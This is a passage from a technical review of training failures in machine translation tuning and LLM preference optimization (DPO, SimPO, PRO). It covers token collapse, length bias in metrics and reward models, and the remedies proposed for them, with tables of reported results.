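| SimPO, fine-tuned | 3× | 3.0 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
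| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

Ordinary DPO didn't collapse, even with three times the training, because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response. With 182 tokens in an average response, a small lead on each token is enough to satisfy the loss. The per-token loss with β = 0.12 keeps increasing the average lead until it reaches about 42, which is larger than the gap that prevents the model from generating junk tokens. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made no difference, so the reference model doesn't explain DPO's stability.

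SimPO is in between. It ruined the output of base models even without collapsing, and the samples became strings of unrelated words, which ordinary repetition counts don't detect. When training started from a fine-tuned model with SimPO's usual settings, it worked well at first and then got worse with more training, though neither of those runs collapsed.

The per-token runs were a stress test, since they mostly started from base models without fine-tuning and their β was about a twentieth of SimPO's. The 14 collapses in 17 lineages therefore don't mean that most preference training is close to collapse. The more practical lesson is that the usual training metrics can look fine throughout. Across 17 runs from Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers (correlation −0.78).

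**Remedies.** Adding a likelihood term is an obvious way to keep the preferred response probable. Li and colleagues tested one with a weight of 1.0 on the driving data, training for three times the original length. Only 2% of samples were degenerate, but 71% of the lost probability still went to one rare token, now at positions after the end of the answer, where the likelihood term has no effect. DPO-Positive, which penalizes any fall in the preferred response's probability below its starting value, left 81% of the lost probability on one token and 24% of samples degenerate. For N-DPO, described in the previous section, the figures were 78% and 18%.

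Their own remedy combines the likelihood term with the subtraction from the second causal test and penalizes the offset's length, how strongly it favors any one token, or both. In four base models, no token then took more than 20% of the lost probability, and accuracy on unseen pairs stayed within about two points of comparable untreated runs. On Llama-2, however, 6% to 12% of samples were still degenerate, more than with the likelihood term alone. On UltraFeedback the two tied, with win rates of 65% and 64%. The extra penalties seem to remove a hidden weakness but make little difference to the text people would see.

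The remedy also eventually stopped working in two OLMo models. At six times the original length, probability shifted to other tokens, such as punctuation and the end marker. A further penalty on the position-specific changes fixed this for OLMo 3 but not for OLMo 2.

### Whether these are one mechanism

Peakiness and squeezing come from the same softmax formula, and Ren and Sutherland cite the translation results to support their own. But the two effects start from opposite updates. In translation, sharpening came mostly from rewarding tokens that were already likely, as in the "Push A up" column of the table. Even a constant reward of 1, which involves no negative updates, sharpened the model. Squeezing requires lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely, which REINFORCE seldom does because it rarely samples them.

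Ren and Sutherland argue that centering the rewards makes some of them negative, which should increase peakiness. They credit their supporting figures to Choshen, but the figures come from Kiegeland and Kreutzer and give the argument mixed support. Subtracting the average reward increased the sharpening slightly, from 89% to 95%, but rescaling the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5 left it at 88%. Negative updates apparently make little difference when the model generates its own samples.

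It seems best to treat them as two routes to the same result, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Sampling at a higher temperature reduced peakiness in translation, but this fix can't be applied to DPO on fixed pairs, which doesn't sample during training.

The offset in *ECHO* also differs from squeezing, which makes likely tokens likelier, because "textt" started out among the least likely tokens. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their mechanism also depends on hidden states that many positions share, which the simple model with one score per token leaves out.

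### What translation predicted

The translation record supports a prediction of sharpening, which preference training confirms, but it gives much less reason to expect repetition. None of the BLEU-trained systems above fell into loops, which their training discouraged in two ways. BLEU counts a repeated word as correct only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a loop scores badly. The systems also kept generating new candidates, so a loop that became likely would soon have appeared in a candidate set and lost probability. The "Mallorca!" outputs appeared when the score no longer punished repetition. Ordinary DPO has no score that punishes repetition and generates no new candidates during training.

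The closest precedent for collapse is a failure that Edunov and colleagues described in a footnote, which occurred when they added human references to the candidates. Their models gave low probability to nearly everything while still ranking the reference first, and the quality of their generated text collapsed. This fairly describes *ECHO*'s models too, and the losses have the same form. A reader of that footnote could have predicted that ranking would improve while generation failed, but not that so much of the probability would end up on a single junk token.

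## Length errors in translation training

Length drift is more clearly documented in translation than the other failures because researchers only had to count words to measure it. Sequence-level training made translations too short in some systems and too long in others. The direction depended mostly on the score that training optimized, but sometimes on the method for choosing pairs or on the training sentences.

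The usual measure of length error is the length ratio, the number of words in a system's output divided by the number in the references. A ratio of 0.95 means the output is 5% shorter than the references.

### Short translations from PRO

The Moses toolkit, widely used software for statistical translation, had an option to run a few rounds of minimum error rate training after PRO, just to correct the length. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) investigated why PRO needed this. They tuned Arabic-English systems on news and web text with four reference translations per sentence, and on TED talks with one. On the tuning data, PRO's length ratio was 0.98 for the news and between 0.95 and 0.96 for the talks. Minimum error rate training came within 0.5% of the right length every time.

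One suspected cause of the length errors was BLEU+1, the smoothed version of BLEU that PRO uses for single sentences. Suppose an output contains h word sequences of a given length and m of them match the reference. BLEU+1 replaces the precision m/h with (m + 1)/(h + 1).

For the earlier eight-word reference, "the committee will publish its report on Monday", the output "the committee will release its report" has n-gram precisions of 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0/3, so plain BLEU is 0. Smoothing changes the precisions to 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, with a geometric mean of 0.49. The brevity penalty stays at exp(1 − 8/6), or 0.72, so smoothed BLEU is 0.35.

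BLEU+1 raises the precision by counting an extra match but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. Nakov and colleagues argue that this is inconsistent, because an extra match implies an extra word in the reference. By their reasoning, the penalty should compare the output with nine words instead of eight, which would make the penalty 0.61 and the score 0.30. They argue that, with the penalty unchanged, BLEU+1 penalizes omissions less than BLEU does.

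The other main suspected cause was scoring each sentence separately. BLEU for a whole test set adds up the lengths before comparing them. If two references have 10 words each and the outputs have 8 and 12, the totals match and there is no penalty. When the sentences are scored separately, the 8-word output has its score multiplied by 0.78. The 12-word output does not offset this penalty, and its surplus words lower its precision. Exceeding the reference length therefore never helps a single sentence's score, and small shortfalls add up over the test set.

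The table shows the effect of changing the score that PRO uses. Each cell gives the length ratio on the tuning data, then the change in BLEU on the test data. The last column gives results with the tuning and test sets of talks swapped.

| Score | News | Talks | Talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 (original PRO) | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Sentence BLEU without smoothing | 0.987, +0.13 | 0.970, +0.12 | 0.953, +0.04 |
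| BLEU+1, one word added to reference length | 0.988, +0.20 | 0.987, +0.04 | 0.991, +0.65 |
| BLEU+1 with a bonus for long outputs | 0.993, +0.37 | 1.030, −0.92 | 1.037, −0.36 |
| BLEU over a running collection of sentences | 1.000, +0.14 | 1.000, −0.14 | 1.000, +0.29 |

The version with a bonus lets the brevity penalty rise above 1 for outputs longer than the reference, and adjusts the reference lengths after each round according to how far off the total length was. It gave the best result on news, a gain of 0.37 points, but made translations of the talks too long. The largest gain overall, 0.65 points, came from adding a word to the reference length. Because no fix was best everywhere, Nakov and colleagues recommend trying several and keeping the one that brings the length ratio on the tuning data closest to 1.

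The argument about smoothing is weaker than the success of the fix suggests. Removing the smoothing barely helped on the swapped talks, where the length problem was worst. Smoothing also adds one to the output's counts, not just to the matches. If smoothing therefore counts as adding a word to the output, the lengths to compare are seven and nine, and the penalty is 0.75, milder than before. In practice, the fix pushes each output to be one word longer than its reference. In a sentence of 20 to 25 words, the extra word adds 4% to 5%, about the size of the shortfall on the talks.

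The evidence that sentence-level scoring shortens translations is stronger. When PRO used BLEU computed over a running collection of sentences, its length on the tuning data was exactly right on all three datasets. The margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA), a tuning method that normally uses such a collection, has no length problem, but its length ratio dropped to between 0.97 and 0.99 when it used BLEU+1 for single sentences. Its output was still longer than PRO's with BLEU+1, so some of the bias seems to come from PRO itself. Changing how PRO selects its pairs made little difference to the length.

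### A runaway toward very long outputs

If smoothing was the cause, tuning on longer sentences should have helped, because adding one matters less when the counts are large. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel tried this on the longest half of their Arabic-English news tuning set. *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013) reports a test score of 44.6 BLEU, compared with 47.5 for minimum error rate training on the same sentences.

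The "monsters" of the title are dispreferred candidates that are several times too long and consist mostly of garbage. The table shows one tuning run. Lengths are average word counts, and BLEU+1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Round | Preferred candidates | Dispreferred candidates | References | BLEU+1 of dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 46.4 | 70.5 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
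| 3 | 46.4 | 261.0 | 53.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 248.0 | 53.0 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 47.9 | 229.0 | 52.5 | 2.8 |

In the first round, the preferred candidates were about half a word longer than the dispreferred ones. PRO learned to favor longer translations and changed the weights too much, so the next round produced some far longer translations. These scored badly and became dispreferred examples.

That should have corrected the error, but two features of PRO prevented it. For each sentence, PRO samples 5,000 pairs and keeps the 50 with the largest differences in score. A pair of one decent translation and one 250-word jumble has a difference close to the maximum, so such pairs displace the others. PRO also keeps the candidates from every earlier round, so the jumbles never leave the pool. The classifier then learns mainly to separate translations from jumbles, which many different weights can do,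 and learns almost nothing about which of two reasonable translations is better. The weights changed erratically from round to round and ended up more or less random.

Swapping the scores had suggested that short translations came mostly from the score, but the same test suggested that the long candidates came from the method. MIRA still reached 47.6 BLEU with PRO's score, while PRO fell to 21.4 with MIRA's. Correcting the smoothing raised PRO to only 45.7 and didn't get rid of the long candidates. PRO did reach 47.6, with no such candidates, when it started from weights that minimum error rate training had already found. The problem wasn't specific to Arabic, since tuning on the longer half of a Spanish-English set lowered PRO's result by 2.5 points.

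The remedies filter the pairs. The table gives the average test BLEU over three runs, and the standard deviation between runs, for tuning on the long half. It gives only the average for tuning on the full set.

| Filter | Long half | Standard deviation | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.70 | 0.27 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 5 words | 48.09 | 0.02 | 47.73 |
| Scores differ by at most 10 points | 47.94 | 0.17 | 47.77 |
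| Accept pairs at random | 47.87 | 0.15 | 47.59 |
| Drop candidates with unusual lengths (over 2 standard deviations) | 46.68 | 2.01 | 47.49 |

The cap on length differences worked best and made the results about thirteen times more consistent. Accepting pairs at random worked nearly as well, because PRO no longer selected the most extreme ones. Filtering out unusual lengths worked poorly, possibly because very long candidates look normal in a pool full of them.

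On the full tuning set, none of these filters helped much, and random acceptance made the results slightly worse because some of the pairs it accepted had no important difference to learn from. The filters protect against a rare breakdown but don't improve tuning that already works. Nakov and colleagues still recommend the length cap as a default because very long candidates can appear in any PRO run, even if they seldom dominate it.

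Ordinary DPO can't produce this kind of runaway feedback because its pairs are fixed. A procedure that generates responses in rounds, keeps the old ones and pairs the best with the worst would meet all the conditions for it.

### Scores that favor long or short translations

Unlike BLEU, the translation score METEOR measures recall directly: how much of the reference appears in the output. If P is the fraction of output words that match and R is the fraction of reference words that match, the core of METEOR is

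F = P · R / (α · P + (1 − α) · R)

Another factor penalizes matches that are scattered or out of order. The weight α sets how much recall counts. Suppose the reference has eight words, one output contains six of them and nothing else, and another contains all eight plus four extra words. With α at 0.5, the short output scores 0.86 and the padded one 0.80. With α at 0.85, the scores are 0.78 and 0.93.

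Denkowski and Lavie (2011) chose the value 0.85 in *Meteor 1.3* because it agreed best with how people ranked English translations. They then used several versions of METEOR in minimum error rate training of an Urdu-English system. The table gives results on news text. The versions also differ in other parameters, such as how much credit a synonym gets.

| Version of METEOR | α | BLEU | Edits per 100 reference words |
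|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to how much editing translations needed | 0.40 | 25.2 | 66.7 |
| Balanced, for tuning | 0.50 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
| Fitted to ratings of adequacy | 0.75 | 22.9 | 77.3 |
| Fitted to human rankings | 0.85 | 19.3 | 94.6 |

The more a version rewarded recall, the worse the system did on the other two scores. Tuning on BLEU gave 23.7 BLEU and 72.5 edits, so tuning on the balanced version did better even in BLEU score. Denkowski and Lavie explain that the translations people judge to evaluate a metric usually come from systems tuned on BLEU, which keeps their length reasonable. A metric can reward recall heavily in that setting without harm, but a system trained on the metric can raise its score by adding words.

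Readers may mind length errors less than the automatic scores suggest. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) compared Arabic-English systems tuned on the default METEOR, with an α of 0.8, and on a balanced version, with an α of 0.5. The default gave 41.2 BLEU and the balanced version gave 45.0. But when people compared the translations of 200 sentences, they preferred the balanced system's only 51.5% of the time, which could easily be chance. They did clearly reject the system tuned with the most extreme α, 0.95, choosing a BLEU-tuned system over it 62% of the time.

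A metric can also pick up a preference for length from human labels. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (Stanojević, 2015) examines BEER, a metric trained on human rankings of translations. According to Stanojević, people often prefer extra information that might be wrong to missing information. Tuning on BEER produced translations 15.7% longer than the references, compared with 3.0% for tuning on BLEU. BEER and METEOR both scored the longer translations higher, so anyone relying on those two metrics would have seen an improvement.

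The remedy was to retrain BEER on pairs from the candidate lists that translation systems produce, which vary far more in quality than the finished translations people had ranked. The original BEER labeled these pairs. Tuning on the retrained metric gave a length ratio of 0.997 and almost the same BLEU score as tuning on BLEU. It isn't obvious why labels from a biased metric should remove the bias, and the two-page paper describes the method only as a form of adaptation to new data. The source of the problem is still relevant to preference optimization, because DPO also learns from comparisons and often makes models wordier.

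Translation edit rate (TER), which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, has the opposite effect. Wrong and missing words each count as one edit, so including a doubtful word helps only if it is likely to be right. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) recounts that He and Way warned in 2009 that systems tuned on TER would tend to produce overly short sentences. They thought the bias was fairly harmless for evaluation as long as nobody built a system to exploit it, but tuning on TER exploits it automatically.

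### What systems learn from the tuning sentences

The choice of tuning sentences affects length even with the score fixed. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, define verbosity as the number of target words per source word, which varies between datasets partly because some human translators use more words than others. They split Arabic-English and Spanish-English tuning sets by sentence length, tuned on each part and then translated that same part.

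With minimum error rate training, the length of the translations closely followed the verbosity of the references (correlation 0.98), but with PRO the correlation was only 0.44. PRO's length ratio depended more on the length of the source sentences (correlation 0.67). Training on short sentences made its translations slightly too short, and training on longer ones made them increasingly long. Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which distorts small counts more than large ones.

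The effect can be large. In *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, Nakov and Vogel (2017) tuned an Arabic-English system with PRO on different halves of one dataset, using a single reference translation. They capped the score difference within each pair to prevent the runaway described above.

| Tuning sentences | Length ratio on test set | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 27.4 |
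| All | 0.934 | 28.9 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 29.5 |

Tuning on the longest half of the sentences worked best, even though it used only half the data and its mix of news and web text was less like the test set. Most of the change in length probably came from one weight, the penalty for each word, which fell as the tuning sentences got longer. Other weights changed too, including those that control word order.

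Matching the verbosity of the tuning data helps only if the test data is equally verbose, and a small tuning set may be unusually verbose or terse by chance. Dhar, Thokchom and Singh (2026), in *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair*, built systems for Pnar, a language of northeastern India, and used minimum error rate training to tune 14 weights on 300 sentences. The outputs were too long, and BLEU dropped by 2.5 points into English and 3.2 points into Pnar. Dhar and colleagues suspect that the weights had fitted the length statistics of those sentences.

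### Short translations from wide beams

Neural systems can produce translations that are too short even without sequence-level training. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) trained several systems at the token level and changed only the beam size. A wider beam finds more probable outputs, so one would expect better translations.

| Beam size, Russian-English | 10 | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
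|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 24.9 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| BLEU with a per-word reward | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 25.7 |

With a beam of 1,000, 37% of the translations were empty. This happens because each additional token lowers an output's log-probability, while a finished output's stays the same. In one example, the empty translation of a sentence about Olympic rowing has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that after three steps. But at the first step, 621 other first tokens are more probable than ending the sentence, so a beam of 10 discards the empty translation immediately. A beam of 1,000 keeps it and eventually selects it, revealing a flaw in the model's probabilities that the narrow beam had hidden.

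Murray and Chiang compared two simple corrections. One is length normalization, which ranks outputs by their average log-probability per token, the quantity in SimPO's loss. The other is a per-word reward, a constant γ added for each token:

rewarded score = log p(y | x) + γ · |y|

Suppose a 5-token output has a log-probability of −2.5 and a 10-token output has −4.0. The short output has the higher plain score. With length normalization, the long one scores higher, because its average log-probability per token is −0.4 and the short one's is −0.5. With a reward of γ per token, the long one scores higher if γ is above 0.3, because its five additional tokens have to make up a difference of 1.5.

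Length normalization has no parameter to tune, but the reward's γ does need tuning. After ordinary training, Murray and Chiang translated about 1,000 held-out sentences repeatedly, raising γ when the outputs were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. The best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 depending on the languages and the beam size, so a value from one system may not suit another. Both corrections removed most of the damage from wide beams. The reward did slightly better on Russian-English, and normalization did slightly better on German-English.

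Length errors from training and from search need different fixes. PRO's short translations came from the weights it had learned, and changing the score or the training sentences fixed them. In the neural systems, short translations depended on the beam, and correcting how the search ranks outputs fixed them without retraining.

Murray and Chiang find it strange that length normalization changes how a system ranks its outputs but not how it trains. The sequence likelihood loss that Edunov and colleagues used, and later SimPO, remove this mismatch by using the average log-probability in training too. The argument for matching training to ranking applies less to a chatbot that samples a single response token by token, because it never uses length normalization to rank finished outputs.

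### Length bias in learned metrics

Translation researchers have largely replaced BLEU with neural metrics, which have length biases of their own. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied neural metrics that need no reference translation, in ten languages paired with English. Some were networks trained on human ratings, such as MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. Others were general language models that list a translation's errors, with a deduction for each.

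In one experiment, six metrics scored professional translations that were treated as free of errors. They scored the first segment of each document, then the first two, and so on up to five. The scores should have stayed the same because the quality did, but all six metrics gave lower scores to the five-segment passages than to the single segments in every language pair. The drop was 4 to 8 points out of 100 for MetricX-24 and up to 13.5 for one of the language models used as a metric.

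A second experiment is more relevant to training because it compares different translations of the same source, like those in a candidate set. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. A metric with no length bias would prefer the shorter translation in half of the pairs.

| Metric | Prefers the shorter, from English | Prefers the shorter, into English |
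|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics slightly favor shorter translations, though not in every language. Two of the language models are close to neutral, and Gemini favors longer translations. Penalizing long passages therefore doesn't imply favoring the more concise of two translations.

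The researchers trace MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data. Long passages without errors are rare there, so the metric learned to associate length with errors. Larger versions were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by the length, reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments.

Zhang and colleagues tested the metrics but didn't train translation systems on them. Based on what happened with METEOR and TER, training a system on MetricX-24 would probably make its translations shorter, and training one on Gemini's judgments would probably make them longer.

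## Length inflation in preference optimization

Preference optimization usually makes a chatbot's answers longer. Researchers have proposed several causes. People and reward models may favor long answers, the preferred responses in the training data may be longer, DPO's sums over tokens may give long responses more influence, and training may make the end marker less likely. These causes overlap, since raters who favor long answers also produce data in which the preferred responses are longer.

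### How much answers lengthen

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study the problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human preferences, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). On average, the trained models' answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data. A smaller β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers. In one run on HH, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer.

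Later studies mostly found smaller increases. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback for *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO and four remedies explained below.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
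| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers by 8% to 41%, but it shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench by 11%. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and found that DPO barely changed the length of its answers, from 421 tokens to 422. They attribute this to Meta's extensive earlier training of the model, but that can't explain why Liu and colleagues saw the same model's answers grow by a fifth. Lu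 and colleagues did find a large increase with a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, from 262 tokens to 372.

### Raters and reward models that favor length

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. This isn't all bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. DPO on these judgments lengthened answers by 96 tokens (33%) for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 68 tokens (22%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

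The same annotators favored responses with Markdown formatting as strongly as they favored longer ones. DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62% in the small model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, changes no bigger than the uncertainty between runs. These shares are adjusted for length, so they exclude any formatting that comes with longer answers. Raters' tastes matter, but equally strong preferences had a clear effect on length and almost none on formatting, so something about DPO or the models seems to make length especially easy to change.

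Reward models don't all favor long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school math problems. Each problem came with an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, and several newer models chose it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. If one of these newer models labelled the pairs for DPO, answers might well get shorter.

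Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in either direction without retraining. They took the average difference between the reward model's hidden states for padded and concise correct answers, then removed the component along that difference from the hidden state before the model computed its score. This didn't lower accuracy on the concise answers.

### Longer preferred responses in the data

In HH, the preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and the dispreferred ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are consistent with some increase in length after preference optimization, but not with the doubling that occurred. A model that only imitated the preferred responses would write about 80 tokens on HH.

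Park and colleagues looked for the source of the extra length in the implicit reward, β · log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). This reward had little or no relation to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. They conclude that DPO learns a preference for length that shows up mainly outside the training data, much as a separate reward model can overrate outputs unlike those it was trained on.

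However, part of this correlation may be automatic. The tokens a model generates are on average more probable under that model than under the reference model, because the average difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. If the divergence is 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer typically has a log-ratio of 5 and a 300-token answer has a log-ratio of 15, even if length played no part in what the model learned.

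### The summed log-ratio

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO's sums over tokens favor long responses whether or not the labels are biased. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both a 300-token response and a 100-token response. The model has not learned to tell the responses apart.

| | Long response preferred | Short response preferred |
|---|---|---|
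| Log-ratio of the preferred response | 300 × 0.02 = 6 | 100 × 0.02 = 2 |
| Log-ratio of the dispreferred response | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 300 × 0.02 = 6 |
| Margin | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| DPO loss (0.693 at the start) | 0.513 | 0.913 |
| Weight of the next update, as a multiple of β | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the loss used per-token averages, both margins would be 0. With sums, the margin is positive for the first pair, which lowers the loss, and negative for the second, which raises it.

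Lu and colleagues add that pairs with a long preferred response contribute more to the gradient and so make the model wordy, but this is less clear. A long response contributes more terms, one for each token, whether it is preferred or rejected. DPO also gives less weight to pairs with a large margin, so here the pair with the short preferred response gets more weight. If every token lost 0.02 instead, as can happen under likelihood displacement, the two columns would swap margins. In a dataset with equal numbers of each kind of pair, these effects would roughly cancel at the start of training. Summing over tokens probably magnifies a length gap in the data more than it creates one.

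To test their account, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. They trained the Tulu model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. DPO averaged 51.0 with the first set and 40.6 with the second. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, its score was 37.9 with the first set and 6.0 with the second. With their length-corrected loss, SamPO, the averages were 50.8 and 49.7. DPO's sums over tokens thus make training very sensitive to which response is longer. But these scores measure accuracy, not how long the models' answers became.

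Liu and colleagues offer a different derivation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities p(y⁺ | x) and p(y⁻ | x), and find that the ratio of the two derivatives has magnitude p(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁺ | x). Because long responses have far lower probabilities, they conclude that DPO concentrates on whichever response is longer.

This doesn't follow, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities themselves. When a response has a tiny probability, the derivative with respect to that probability is huge, but a change in the parameters moves the probability by a proportionally tiny amount, so the two factors cancel exactly. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are the same size for both responses, whatever their lengths.

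### The end marker

A model writes a longer answer only if it generates the end marker later. If the marker had a probability of 1% at every token, answers would average 100 tokens, and at 0.5% they would average 200. Real models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence, so the marker's probability matters mostly at the ends of sentences and paragraphs.

This suggests how DPO could lengthen answers when preferred responses are longer than dispreferred ones. A 300-token response contains 299 decisions to continue and one to stop. If it is preferred to a 100-token response, DPO reinforces continuing at 299 positions and discourages it at only 99. It also lowers the probability of stopping where the short response ended. Only a few of these positions are plausible places to stop, but the long response has more such places than the short one.

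Meta left the end marker out of the DPO loss for Llama 3 to prevent repetition and abrupt endings. The loss then no longer changes the marker's probability directly, but it still does so indirectly when it changes the probability of tokens that continue the text. The answer lengths above can't separate this cause from the others. Recording the marker's probability at the end of each paragraph during training would test this more directly.

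### A length penalty in the margin

Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts α · |y| from the reward in the objective that DPO starts from, then repeats the derivation. If m is the ordinary DPO margin, the loss becomes

L = −log σ( m + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

The new term weakens the incentive for length, even though it is positive when the preferred response is longer. Training can't change the term, so it accounts for part of the preference in advance and leaves the model less to learn from that pair. With an α of 0.01 and lengths of 300 and 100, the term is 2 if the long response is preferred, which lowers the pair's starting weight from 0.5β to 0.12β. If the short response is preferred, the term is −2 and the starting weight rises to 0.88β.

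On HH and TL;DR, models trained with a small β and the penalty wrote answers about as long as those from models trained with a β of 0.5 and no penalty, but their win rates were nearly 20% and 15% higher. After two passes through HH, the penalized model's answers were about half as long as ordinary DPO's and won more often. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor longer answers, so its length bias probably doesn't explain the improvement.

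The right α is hard to find. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 and got answers close to their original length. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that an α of 0.02 cut the small model's answers from 289 tokens to 138, so they used 0.005.

### Averaging, sampling and discounting tokens

SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of the sum. When Meng and colleagues removed this length normalization, the models wrote long, repetitive answers, and length-controlled win rates fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the other. In most cases, normalization shortened answers, by up to 25%.

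That comparison is between SimPO and a summed loss with no reference model. DPO's reference model cancels part of the effect of length, because long responses have low log-probabilities under both the policy and the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for the summed loss with no reference model, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for SimPO. Even so, DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. SimPO lengthened Gemma-2-9B's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 17%.

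SamPO keeps DPO's log-ratios but uses equally many tokens from both responses. If n is the length of the shorter response, SamPO picks n tokens at random from the longer one, and the margin is

m = β · (sum of n log-ratios from y⁺) − β · (sum of n log-ratios from y⁻)

In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, both sums are 2 and the margin is 0. SamPO reduced the Tulu model's answers from DPO's 372 tokens to 339, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 15.0% to 17.6%. For Pythia, it cut the average on HH from 250 tokens to 113 but raised the average on TL;DR from 54 to 70. SimPO did far worse in the same tests. Its HH answers averaged 15 tokens, and it sometimes replied "Sure!" where the preferred response promised to provide links.

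Liu and colleagues' LD-DPO counts all the tokens but discounts the surplus ones. It replaces the longer response's log-probability with

Σ log p(yᵢ) for i ≤ n + α · Σ log p(yᵢ) for i > n

where p(yᵢ) is the probability of token i given everything before it, and n is again the length of the shorter response. An α of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and an α of 0 ignores the surplus. With an α of 0.5, a 300-token response compared with a 100-token one counts roughly like a 200-token response.

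LD-DPO gave shorter answers than DPO in all six settings and had the highest length-controlled win rate in each. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its rate was 44.0%, compared with 40.2% for DPO. Some of this lead may come from tuning, since Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but list only one setting for each of the other length corrections.

Liu and colleagues also applied the discount to only one side of each pair. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, discounting surplus tokens in preferred responses cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 352, discounting them in dispreferred responses cut it to 351, and doing both cut it to 308. The leverage explanation predicts the opposite result for dispreferred responses, because a long dispreferred response should push the model toward shorter answers, and discounting it should therefore make answers longer. They suggest that DPO mostly suppresses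 the long response in these pairs and does little to promote the short one.

### Estimating the raters' bias

BA-DPO, published in September 2026, learns how much the raters favor an attribute that the developer names in advance. Let δ be 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. The loss is

L = −log σ( m + θ · (δ⁺ − δ⁻) )

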